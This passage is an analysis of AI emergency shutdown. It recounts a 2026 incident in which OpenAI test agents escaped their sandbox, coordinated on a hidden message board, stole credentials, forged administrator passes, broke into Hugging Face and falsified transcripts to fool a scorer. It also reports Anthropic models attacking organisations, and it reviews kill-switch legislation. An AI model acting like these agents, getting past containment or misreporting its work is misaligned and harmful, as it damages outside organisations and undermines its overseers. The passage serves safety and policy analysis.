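He therefore wants governments to secure food, medicines and backup power to prepare for the harm shutdowns cause. Leaders who know that people can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. He also wants power stations to have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass, and robots to stop working unless people regularly authorise them. As with expiring licences for chips, one fault in the authorisation system could stop every robot at once.

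### When to start

Gruetzemacher suggests that responders use each class of measures once an incident's damage reaches a threshold, roughly equal to the damage that the measures themselves would do. This is proportionate, but it can be too slow. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $50 billion and the damage from an incident doubles every day. Responders who wait until the damage reaches $50 billion act three days later than they would have at $6.25 billion. It would be better to compare the cost of the shutdown with the future damage it would probably prevent. But acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, so it would lead to more unnecessary shutdowns.

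There is no generally accepted threshold for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks. They recommend that developers define and practise how staff should escalate a warning, and that governments keep track of large computing resources. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

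The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes five warning levels. At Level 3, several incidents in actual use show a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that an AI is strategically concealing what it does. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. An emergency plan triggered only at Level 5 would start too late, so most of the useful decisions would have to come at Levels 3 and 4, while the evidence was still disputable.

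Governments have begun to include AI in general emergency planning. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This gives officials a reason to prepare, but they would still have to work out which computers to switch off.

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research puts more weight on what happens before an incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of severity. "Deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage but can still be contained. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction. This is narrower than Gruetzemacher's "impossible" category, which also includes futures in which people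 survive but never regain control.

Stix and colleagues recommend easy-to-use emergency plans, but their most practical advice is about where companies use an AI, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do with them. An AI that sorts a power company's maintenance reports, for instance, doesn't need access to the controls of a substation. If it malfunctions, staff can stop it without shutting down any part of the grid. But they expect competition to push companies and governments to grant wider permissions, because an AI that has them can do more work with less supervision.

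## July to September 2026: stopping agents that had left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to stop AI agents that had got past the restrictions of their test environment and reached other organisations' systems. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack vulnerable software, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection, but could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a server that OpenAI ran for this purpose.

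OpenAI first tried to stop the agents by rebuilding the server on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again. Its second attempt began on 19 July, and OpenAI needed ten more days to find the last known running version of the models behind most of the activity.

### The repair of early July

Agents had begun leaving each other messages weeks before, on 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. One agent left a note on the Artifactory server asking for a missing file. Others found it and added their own notes, so the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some of the internet access.

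On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The on-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Their advice is understandable because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, but each agent had been assigned a target other than Artifactory.

On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July, they brought a rebuilt server online, with the known route to administrator access blocked. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

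Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. By that afternoon, they were also exchanging messages again, this time by putting them in folder names.

This response would have been reasonable for an ordinary break-in, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and resuming the tests launched tens of thousands more of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They erased the old messages only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. Two groups of staff had already seen the board, so the main failure was in passing on the warning.

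Erasing the messages also didn't change the model that later did most of the damage, an experimental one that OpenAI never meant to release. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, its training began on 11 June, when agents already had both the message board and a way onto the internet. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during training, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. After the server was rebuilt empty, the new agents still tended to look for ways around its limits.

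With so many agents, even a rare discovery becomes likely. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a new way to communicate. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000 ≈ 98%.

One agent's success may be enough, because other agents can come across its messages. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board.

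### Hugging Face shuts the agents out

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored. The agents ran their first command on one of the company's machines at 16:07 on 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

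Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, eight days before OpenAI said publicly that they were its own. It revoked the credentials they were using and contacted Modal, a cloud company, to cut them off from a customer's container (a walled-off space for running programs) that they had been using as a base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credited the company's own AI tools with much of the detection and analysis. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction covering about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

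Hugging Face could end the agents' access to its systems but could not stop the agents. Some kept running at OpenAI and tried to work out what had happened. One got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

The lockout was also easier because the attack had weakened considerably before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Other agents were still copying the company's source code early on 13 July. The lockout clearly helped, but it is weak evidence that revoking credentials would have stopped the attack at its height.

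### Ten days to stop the models

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, and some of them were still attacking its research network.

| Date and time | Event at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory |
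| 14:43 | Agents have stolen access tokens, which they use to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the new account |
| Later on 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the Hugging Face intrusion and blocks ExploitGym from running |
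| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the experimental model's family and locked its weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more model from the same family |

The first stop came more than five and a half hours after the alert. The alert pointed to accounts on a server, so responders had to work out which test was behind them. Meanwhile, the agents read secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Pausing the tests that used Artifactory while responders investigated would have meant losing some test results. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause the activity if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes.

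In the first hours of 20 July, responders stopped six groups of programs the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories (storage areas on Artifactory) used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then blocked all outbound network access from the research sandboxes and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. These measures were much broader than the early July repair, which had left the shared server in place and allowed the tests to resume.

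OpenAI discovered the connection with Hugging Face during the clean-up, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

OpenAI could have switched off the experimental model first. That model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, so switching it off would have stopped all of those at once, much as revoking a shared key does. It would also have disrupted few people, because only a small number of staff used the model. But on 19 July, responders did not yet know which models were involved, and one of the agents' attacks that day came from a different model. The remaining 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,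 which OpenAI also sold to customers.

OpenAI's list of key events shows no intrusions after 20 July, so blocking the test and the network may have been enough to contain the agents. But six days after staff reported that everything was shut down, OpenAI found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) still in use. It handled little traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it. OpenAI missed it while searching its own systems with full authority over them, so someone searching other people's computers would probably miss more.

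OpenAI has since moved the remaining checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and begun changing the encryption keys. According to Wijk and colleagues, even OpenAI's researchers could not run the model during the investigation.

### The key in the cache

On 13 July, agents stole the digital key that Artifactory used to sign administrator passes. They left the key material and code for using it in the server's cache, where Artifactory keeps files it may need again. Anyone who could reach that part of the cache could read its contents without logging in.

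On 19 July, agents from a different unreleased model found this material and used it to issue themselves a new administrator pass, which Artifactory accepted. They didn't need the old agents or their accounts, or any hidden program still running. Cancelling one pass would not have kept them out for long, because they could make another.

OpenAI would have had to replace the signing key and clear the cache to close this route. Both steps are part of eradication, and stopping the first model would not have closed the route. The cache also held software that agents had disguised under a trusted name so that a later test might fetch and run it. OpenAI found no sign that any test had done so.

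Immediately deleting everything the agents left behind would destroy evidence. OpenAI recognised the connection with Hugging Face only because it had preserved files that the agents had stored outside the company. It is safer to block access to the files, copy them for the investigation and then delete the originals.

### Accounts that OpenAI did not control

The outside files were on a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. From 9 to 13 July, agents used somebody else's account there, whose login details were already public, to store stolen credentials and attack programs. They also sent data through public text-sharing sites and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into public datasets on its own platform.

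Each place had a different owner, so OpenAI's staff could not do all the cleanup themselves. Only Hugging Face or the account holders could replace the 14 user credentials that an agent had found and shared on the message board. JFrog, which develops Artifactory, had to fix the flaws for its other customers. Modal's own systems were not compromised, but one of its customers had to clean a container. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI would notify the owners of other affected services directly, without naming them publicly. OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

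On some of Hugging Face's machines, the agents had installed a small program that checked for new commands every five seconds. It contained no model, so if OpenAI had stopped all its models on 12 July, the program would have kept checking, although no agent would have been left to give it commands.

The models apparently never left OpenAI. OpenAI's report lists the credentials, data and source code that the agents took, and doesn't mention weights. It doesn't explicitly rule out that the agents copied weights, or make clear whether the 956 secrets would have let them do so. But nothing published so far suggests that a copy ran outside OpenAI.

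The agents' programs ran in several places, but the models ran on hardware that OpenAI controlled, so it could switch them off without anyone else's consent. The plans for shutting down an AI spread across the internet don't assume this advantage, and OpenAI would have lost it if the weights had been copied elsewhere.

### How the agents worked together

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most joined quickly once the attack looked promising. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part.

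The board made individual agents easier to replace. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. Others saved their notes on the board in case a reset wiped their sandboxes, and some left scripts that reported to it after their runs had ended. If responders had stopped these agents one at a time, the remaining agents would have kept most of what the stopped ones had learned.

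No single agent was in charge. The one that took over the notes became a leading organiser, but it sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. When the main coordinators stopped on 12 July, activity fell sharply, but another agent was coordinating work by the next day. A later group found the board after 13 July and adopted some of the first group's methods. Removing the board would probably have done more lasting damage to the collaboration than stopping any one agent, although the agents had already replaced the board once.

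The agents posted "HOLD" to make others wait, "VETO" to block a plan and "GO" to approve one. Responders could in principle have posted a false "HOLD", much as people tried in 1988 to stop the Morris worm with its own "pleasequit" variable. There is no report that OpenAI tried this. It would have been unreliable, because some agents ignored requests to pause, and one announced a risky step but gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

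On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began digitally signing important messages. At least 19 agents published keys for this, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. The signatures would have made a false order harder to pass off, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents were trying to pass their test and did not generally aim to survive. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin or end their own runs because the results might help the others. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none of them did so. They also found few signs that agents wanted to hide from people. An AI that expected a shutdown and tried to avoid it could be much harder to stop.

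About 7% of the transcripts nevertheless contained false records. Agents had learned to run one command and make it look as though they had run another, to try to fool the test's automatic scorer. The cases the investigators found were small trials, but responders use such records to decide what to shut down, so they need logs that the agents can't alter.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. The messages support the broad pattern well, but the smaller counts are less certain. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's response, so the account of the shutdown comes mainly from OpenAI.

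OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from this incident, so success on the same records is weak evidence that the system would catch the next one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

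### Anthropic's July disclosures

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had run tests that reached real organisations. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. Mythos 5 had also produced a malicious software package for PyPI, a public library of code for the Python programming language, and the package ran on 15 systems.

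Anthropic probably had the simpler repair, because a wrong setting is easier to correct than a series of unknown flaws. But the setting explains only how the models could reach the outside world, not why they then attacked real organisations.

Stopping the agent would not stop the package, which could run without the agent or the model that wrote it. As with published weights, deleting the official download does not remove the copies that people already have. Fifteen systems are few enough to clean by hand if their owners can be found, but a package that many other programs used could reach thousands of computers before anyone stopped the test.

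Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

### OpenAI's September pause

After the July incident, OpenAI also paused some training of models intended for release. As of 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted the run on 28 August.

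The next pause came within a month. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a DNS filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, which it defined broadly. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both may have contributed.

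The agent's action on 20 September sounds minor next to the intrusion at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's response went much further than in early July. In July, it repaired one server and resumed testing within two days. This time, it stopped other work with the same kind of model before anything similar went wrong there. That makes sense if the models themselves might be the cause, because any of them could then find a gap in another system.

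A model without tools can still answer questions, but it can't run programs or contact other computers by itself. Pausing tool use therefore removes most of the risk that an agent will break into something, and staff can still study how the model reasons. But it also stops much of the work companies want agents to do, so a long pause is expensive.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. As of 7 October, it does not appear to have announced an end to the pause.

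## Since July 2026: shutdown laws, official guidance and stop controls

In July and September 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its agents and how much other work to stop with them. Some American lawmakers want the government to be able to make those decisions. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said publicly that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

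### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill, covers companies that meet three conditions. The company must run an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It must offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

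These conditions exempt small firms, but they also exempt a new company in the year it releases its first large model, however dangerous, because the company had no revenue from the model the year before. The Department of Homeland Security, which would run the scheme, could fix this when it makes its required yearly update to the definitions. The wording may also cover a large cloud company that sells access to another developer's model. That would be useful, because Anthropic had to ask AWS to cut off Claude Fable 5 in June.

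A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down, which the bill does not define further

Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and voluntary standards on how to carry out a shutdown after 180 days, so companies might have to comply with the rules before the standards were available.

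### When Homeland Security could order a stop

The department could issue an order once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
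- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires harm, so the department could act early, for instance when a system had gained unauthorised access to its own weights. But the definition of loss of control is very broad, and arguably covers a customer-service program that pursues an unintended goal by giving away discounts because it has learned to please customers. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

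The bill is also narrower because it requires an incident to have already happened. The June order against Fable would probably not have qualified, since the Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards but nobody had shown that it had caused an incident in use.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill doesn't specify when an order ends.

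Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be ruinous. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to defy an order for a week. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law, which is a stronger threat to a company of that size.

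### Tests and copies outside the developer's control

The bill might not cover the incident its sponsors cited to support it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming" (deliberate attacks on a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing. In the cited incident, OpenAI's agents started in a test, and most ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

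A court might have to decide whether the exception covers the intrusion. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Lieu's copy of the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain why the exception fits the case poorly. Congress could fix this by ending the exception as soon as a test affects anyone who has not agreed to take part.

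H.R. 9917 also has no express clause on copies that the developer doesn't control, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 excluded them from its shutdown duty. The House bill only directs the department, when updating the definitions, to consider how a developer makes its weights available.

This leaves it unclear what a developer that has published its model's weights would have to do. It can't shut down copies on strangers' computers, so on a strict reading it could never comply. On a more sensible reading, it would only have to switch off its own service, and the downloaded copies would keep running. Most people who run those copies would have no duties under the bill, because they either don't sell access or earn less than $500 million from it. An order would therefore work best in a case like OpenAI's, where the models apparently never left the company's hardware.

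### The Senate bill and the prospects in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said the act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it.

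On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further. The Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported on 15 September that senators didn't expect any of the AI bills then before them to advance.

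A third bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would create a federal AI department. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order companies to disconnect potentially dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them.

H.R. 9917 had at least eleven cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If Congress did not, someone would have to reintroduce the bill.

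The November elections probably improved its chances. Democrats won both chambers, and House Democrats chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post. But a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review, describes openings for bipartisan agreement but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

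In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI shutdown, and the government rejected the amendment.

### California's recommendations

California may act sooner than Congress. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including ways for companies and the state to make sure that a dangerous model could be shut down. The group's report came out on 18 November with a press release, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report calls for independent tests throughout a model's development and use, verified plans to contain and shut down models, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

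According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control before issuing an order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the state's emergency office would have to investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

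This is better drafted than H.R. 9917 in that officials would not have to wait for an incident and an order would have to end. The main difficulty is proving that a catastrophe is imminent. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, participants didn't learn who was attacking them until a week after the attack.

The developer would have to act first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would step in if a company refused to contain a system. Al Bayan's Arabic summary, *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, says the state would also step in if the company was unable to contain it. It reports that companies would have to work out procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test these procedures regularly and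 check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Al Bayan's summary acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and treats a full shutdown as a last resort.

Companies now have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The report would shorten this to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. H.R. 9917 would allow 15 days. Even 48 hours is too long for a report to trigger an emergency stop. At the seven-hour doubling time in the opening example, one copy becomes more than 100 in 48 hours. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. A written report can help officials prevent the next incident, but responding to the current one requires a phone call.

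The recommendations depend on auditors being free to give companies bad news. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The experts therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. They also recommend that the state license auditors and withdraw licences from those that aren't independent or competent enough.

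None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

A separate bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, could still hinder state shutdown orders. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown orders aren't on that list, but officials could hardly justify one without the information that audits and reports provide. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

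### What responders should cut

When a government orders a company to stop a system, the company's staff still have to work out what to switch off. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance on this problem. It warned that ending an agent's process may not be enough, and that responders should also cut network and model connections.

Cloud services often restart a program that stops unexpectedly, so an agent may be running again within seconds of someone ending its process. Blocking its connection to the model first avoids this and helps investigators, because the agent's program and its working memory stay intact. But jobs the agent has already started can continue without the model, as in the invoice example, so responders can't leave the other connections open for long.

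Companies have begun to sell stop controls for agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft, whose software connects companies' systems, offers Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it".

This vendor's claim is plausible only for credentials and connections that the product controls. At OpenAI, agents used someone else's storage account and made their own administrator passes. Blocking the credentials a company has issued to its agents would not have stopped either.

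Security software that runs on the device, such as CrowdStrike's, can end a process and cut the machine off from the network, but only if someone has installed it there.

Buyers should ask for an independent test in which the agent has a second credential that the vendor doesn't know about and a job already scheduled on another company's server. The testers would give the stop order and then check the other systems' logs for anything the agent or its jobs did afterwards. The product's own log would not be enough, because it records only what the product can detect.

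### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, responders to a severe alert pause the activity unless they can show in time that the alarm is false. Previously, the activity continued until someone found a reason to stop it.

Under the rule, a pause would have been due at 12:33 on 19 July, five hours before responders began to stop the tests. This assumes that staff would have classed the alert as severe and known what to pause, but working out what to pause took them hours. The rule works only if responders can quickly look up which activity uses which server, or are willing to pause every activity that uses any server.

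The new rule would have helped less on 27 June, when the on-call staff thought they had an innocent explanation for the scanning, because staff could still stop investigating if they accepted a wrong explanation. A second person who had not worked on the test might have asked why the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network.

The amount of lost work is probably bearable. If a company had ten severe alerts a month, failed to clear five of them in time and paused for four hours each time, it would lose 20 of about 720 hours, or just under 3%. It would lose more if each pause stopped a large training run that took a long time to restart.

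Half an hour is still a long time when hundreds of agents are working together, and OpenAI aims to eventually have its systems shut agents down automatically. Knight Capital lacked a circuit breaker of this kind. Like human responders, the breaker would need records that the agents can't alter. It would also need a limit on how much it could stop without a person's approval, because otherwise a fault in it could halt work across the whole company.

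### The case for a legal power to stop an AI

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it remains unclear who would pull the trigger, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The American proposals give different answers:

| Proposal | Who decides | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Anything from one account to the whole system |
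| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | If a system becomes uncontrollable | Any advanced model sold in the US |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | When a system may be dangerous | Its internet connection, or the system itself |
| California's recommendations | The company first, then the state | Before an imminent catastrophe or loss of control | As little as will remove the threat |

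Supporters of a named authority point to the time it takes to persuade a company. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that anyone who noticed a serious problem in another company's AI might need hours, days or longer to reach and convince the right people. In June, Fable was suspended about a day after Amazon warned officials. But the danger was doubtful, so officials may have been right to spend some of that time arguing with Anthropic.

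The June order, which relied on export controls, is better evidence that the government already has a shutdown power, but a poor one. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that no coherent legal framework governs when, or by what standard, the United States may use this power. A law written for the purpose would at least set a standard and provide for an appeal. But H.R. 9917 would leave the existing power in place, so officials who couldn't meet the new standard might go back to export controls.

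A second argument is that companies may not be able to stop their systems when they need to. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says that "no law guarantees" that they can. Anthropic and OpenAI both switched models off without such a law, but OpenAI overlooked a running checkpoint for six days after staff had reported that everything was off. Requiring companies to prove in advance that they can shut their systems down would therefore add more than just requiring them to have that ability. H.R. 9917 requires companies to maintain the ability but requires an audit only after an emergency order. California's plan includes regular tests.

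Another supporter in the same press release predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster" and win customers. That may be true, but if shutdown controls were so profitable, companies would install them without a law.

### What could go wrong

A shutdown law would miss many of the places where AI runs, though its supporters can fairly reply that a narrow law that stops the largest commercial models is worth having. A harder objection is that the law might push customers toward AI that is more difficult to shut down. A power company or bank that fears losing its model to a government order has a reason to run a downloaded copy instead, which nobody outside the company could switch off. This effect may be small, because some companies would run their own copies anyway for privacy or cost.

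Businesses that depend on a model would also bear much of the disruption from stopping it, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. Paul's worry about prescription software is partly mistaken if applied to H.R. 9917, because a hospital would not normally have to build a switch. But the hospital could lose its software when the model's provider received an order. The bill's option of moving users to an earlier version would help if customers had tested that version beforehand. In June, the fallback to an older Claude model did not work everywhere.

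False alarms would be common even if officials were good at judging warnings. Suppose they receive 1,000 warnings a year, of which five are real. If they recognise 95% of the real ones and wrongly believe 2% of the others, they will issue about 25 shutdown orders a year, about 20 of them mistaken. If they first slowed the model for an hour and caught nine out of ten mistakes during that hour, there would be only about two unnecessary shutdowns a year.

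Slowing a model works well when the harm grows with the number of requests, as with an agent that sends spam or attacks many companies. It hardly delays an agent that needs only one more answer to make a bank transfer. Suspending the account or removing the agent's access to the bank would be better in that case, and would not affect other customers.

The last objection is that somebody may misuse the switch. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch itself would cause the catastrophe. A weaker version of this argument is convincing. If one order can stop a model that hospitals and power companies use, an attacker who forges the order can stop it too. Companies could reduce this risk by confirming every order through a second channel, which would delay a shutdown by a few minutes.

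A government might also use the power against a company it dislikes. President Trump's February order against Anthropic followed a dispute over contract terms, and an administration in a similar dispute could use a broad definition of loss of control to justify acting against the company. H.R. 9917 also requires companies to be able to suspend accounts that Homeland Security identifies as likely to break the law or the terms of service, which has little to do with emergencies.

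The bill guards against this with court review and a report to Congress after every order. These safeguards would be stronger if every order expired after a few days unless a judge extended it, and if an independent body had to confirm the technical evidence. Supporters should be able to accept both changes, because neither would delay the first order.

Drills could answer several of the practical objections at once. A provider could switch off a little-used model without telling its resellers the exact hour, then record when each cloud stopped serving it, which customers' software failed, and whether anyone could still start a copy. Customers would find out whether their backups worked. A forged order during the same drill would test whether staff check where orders come from.
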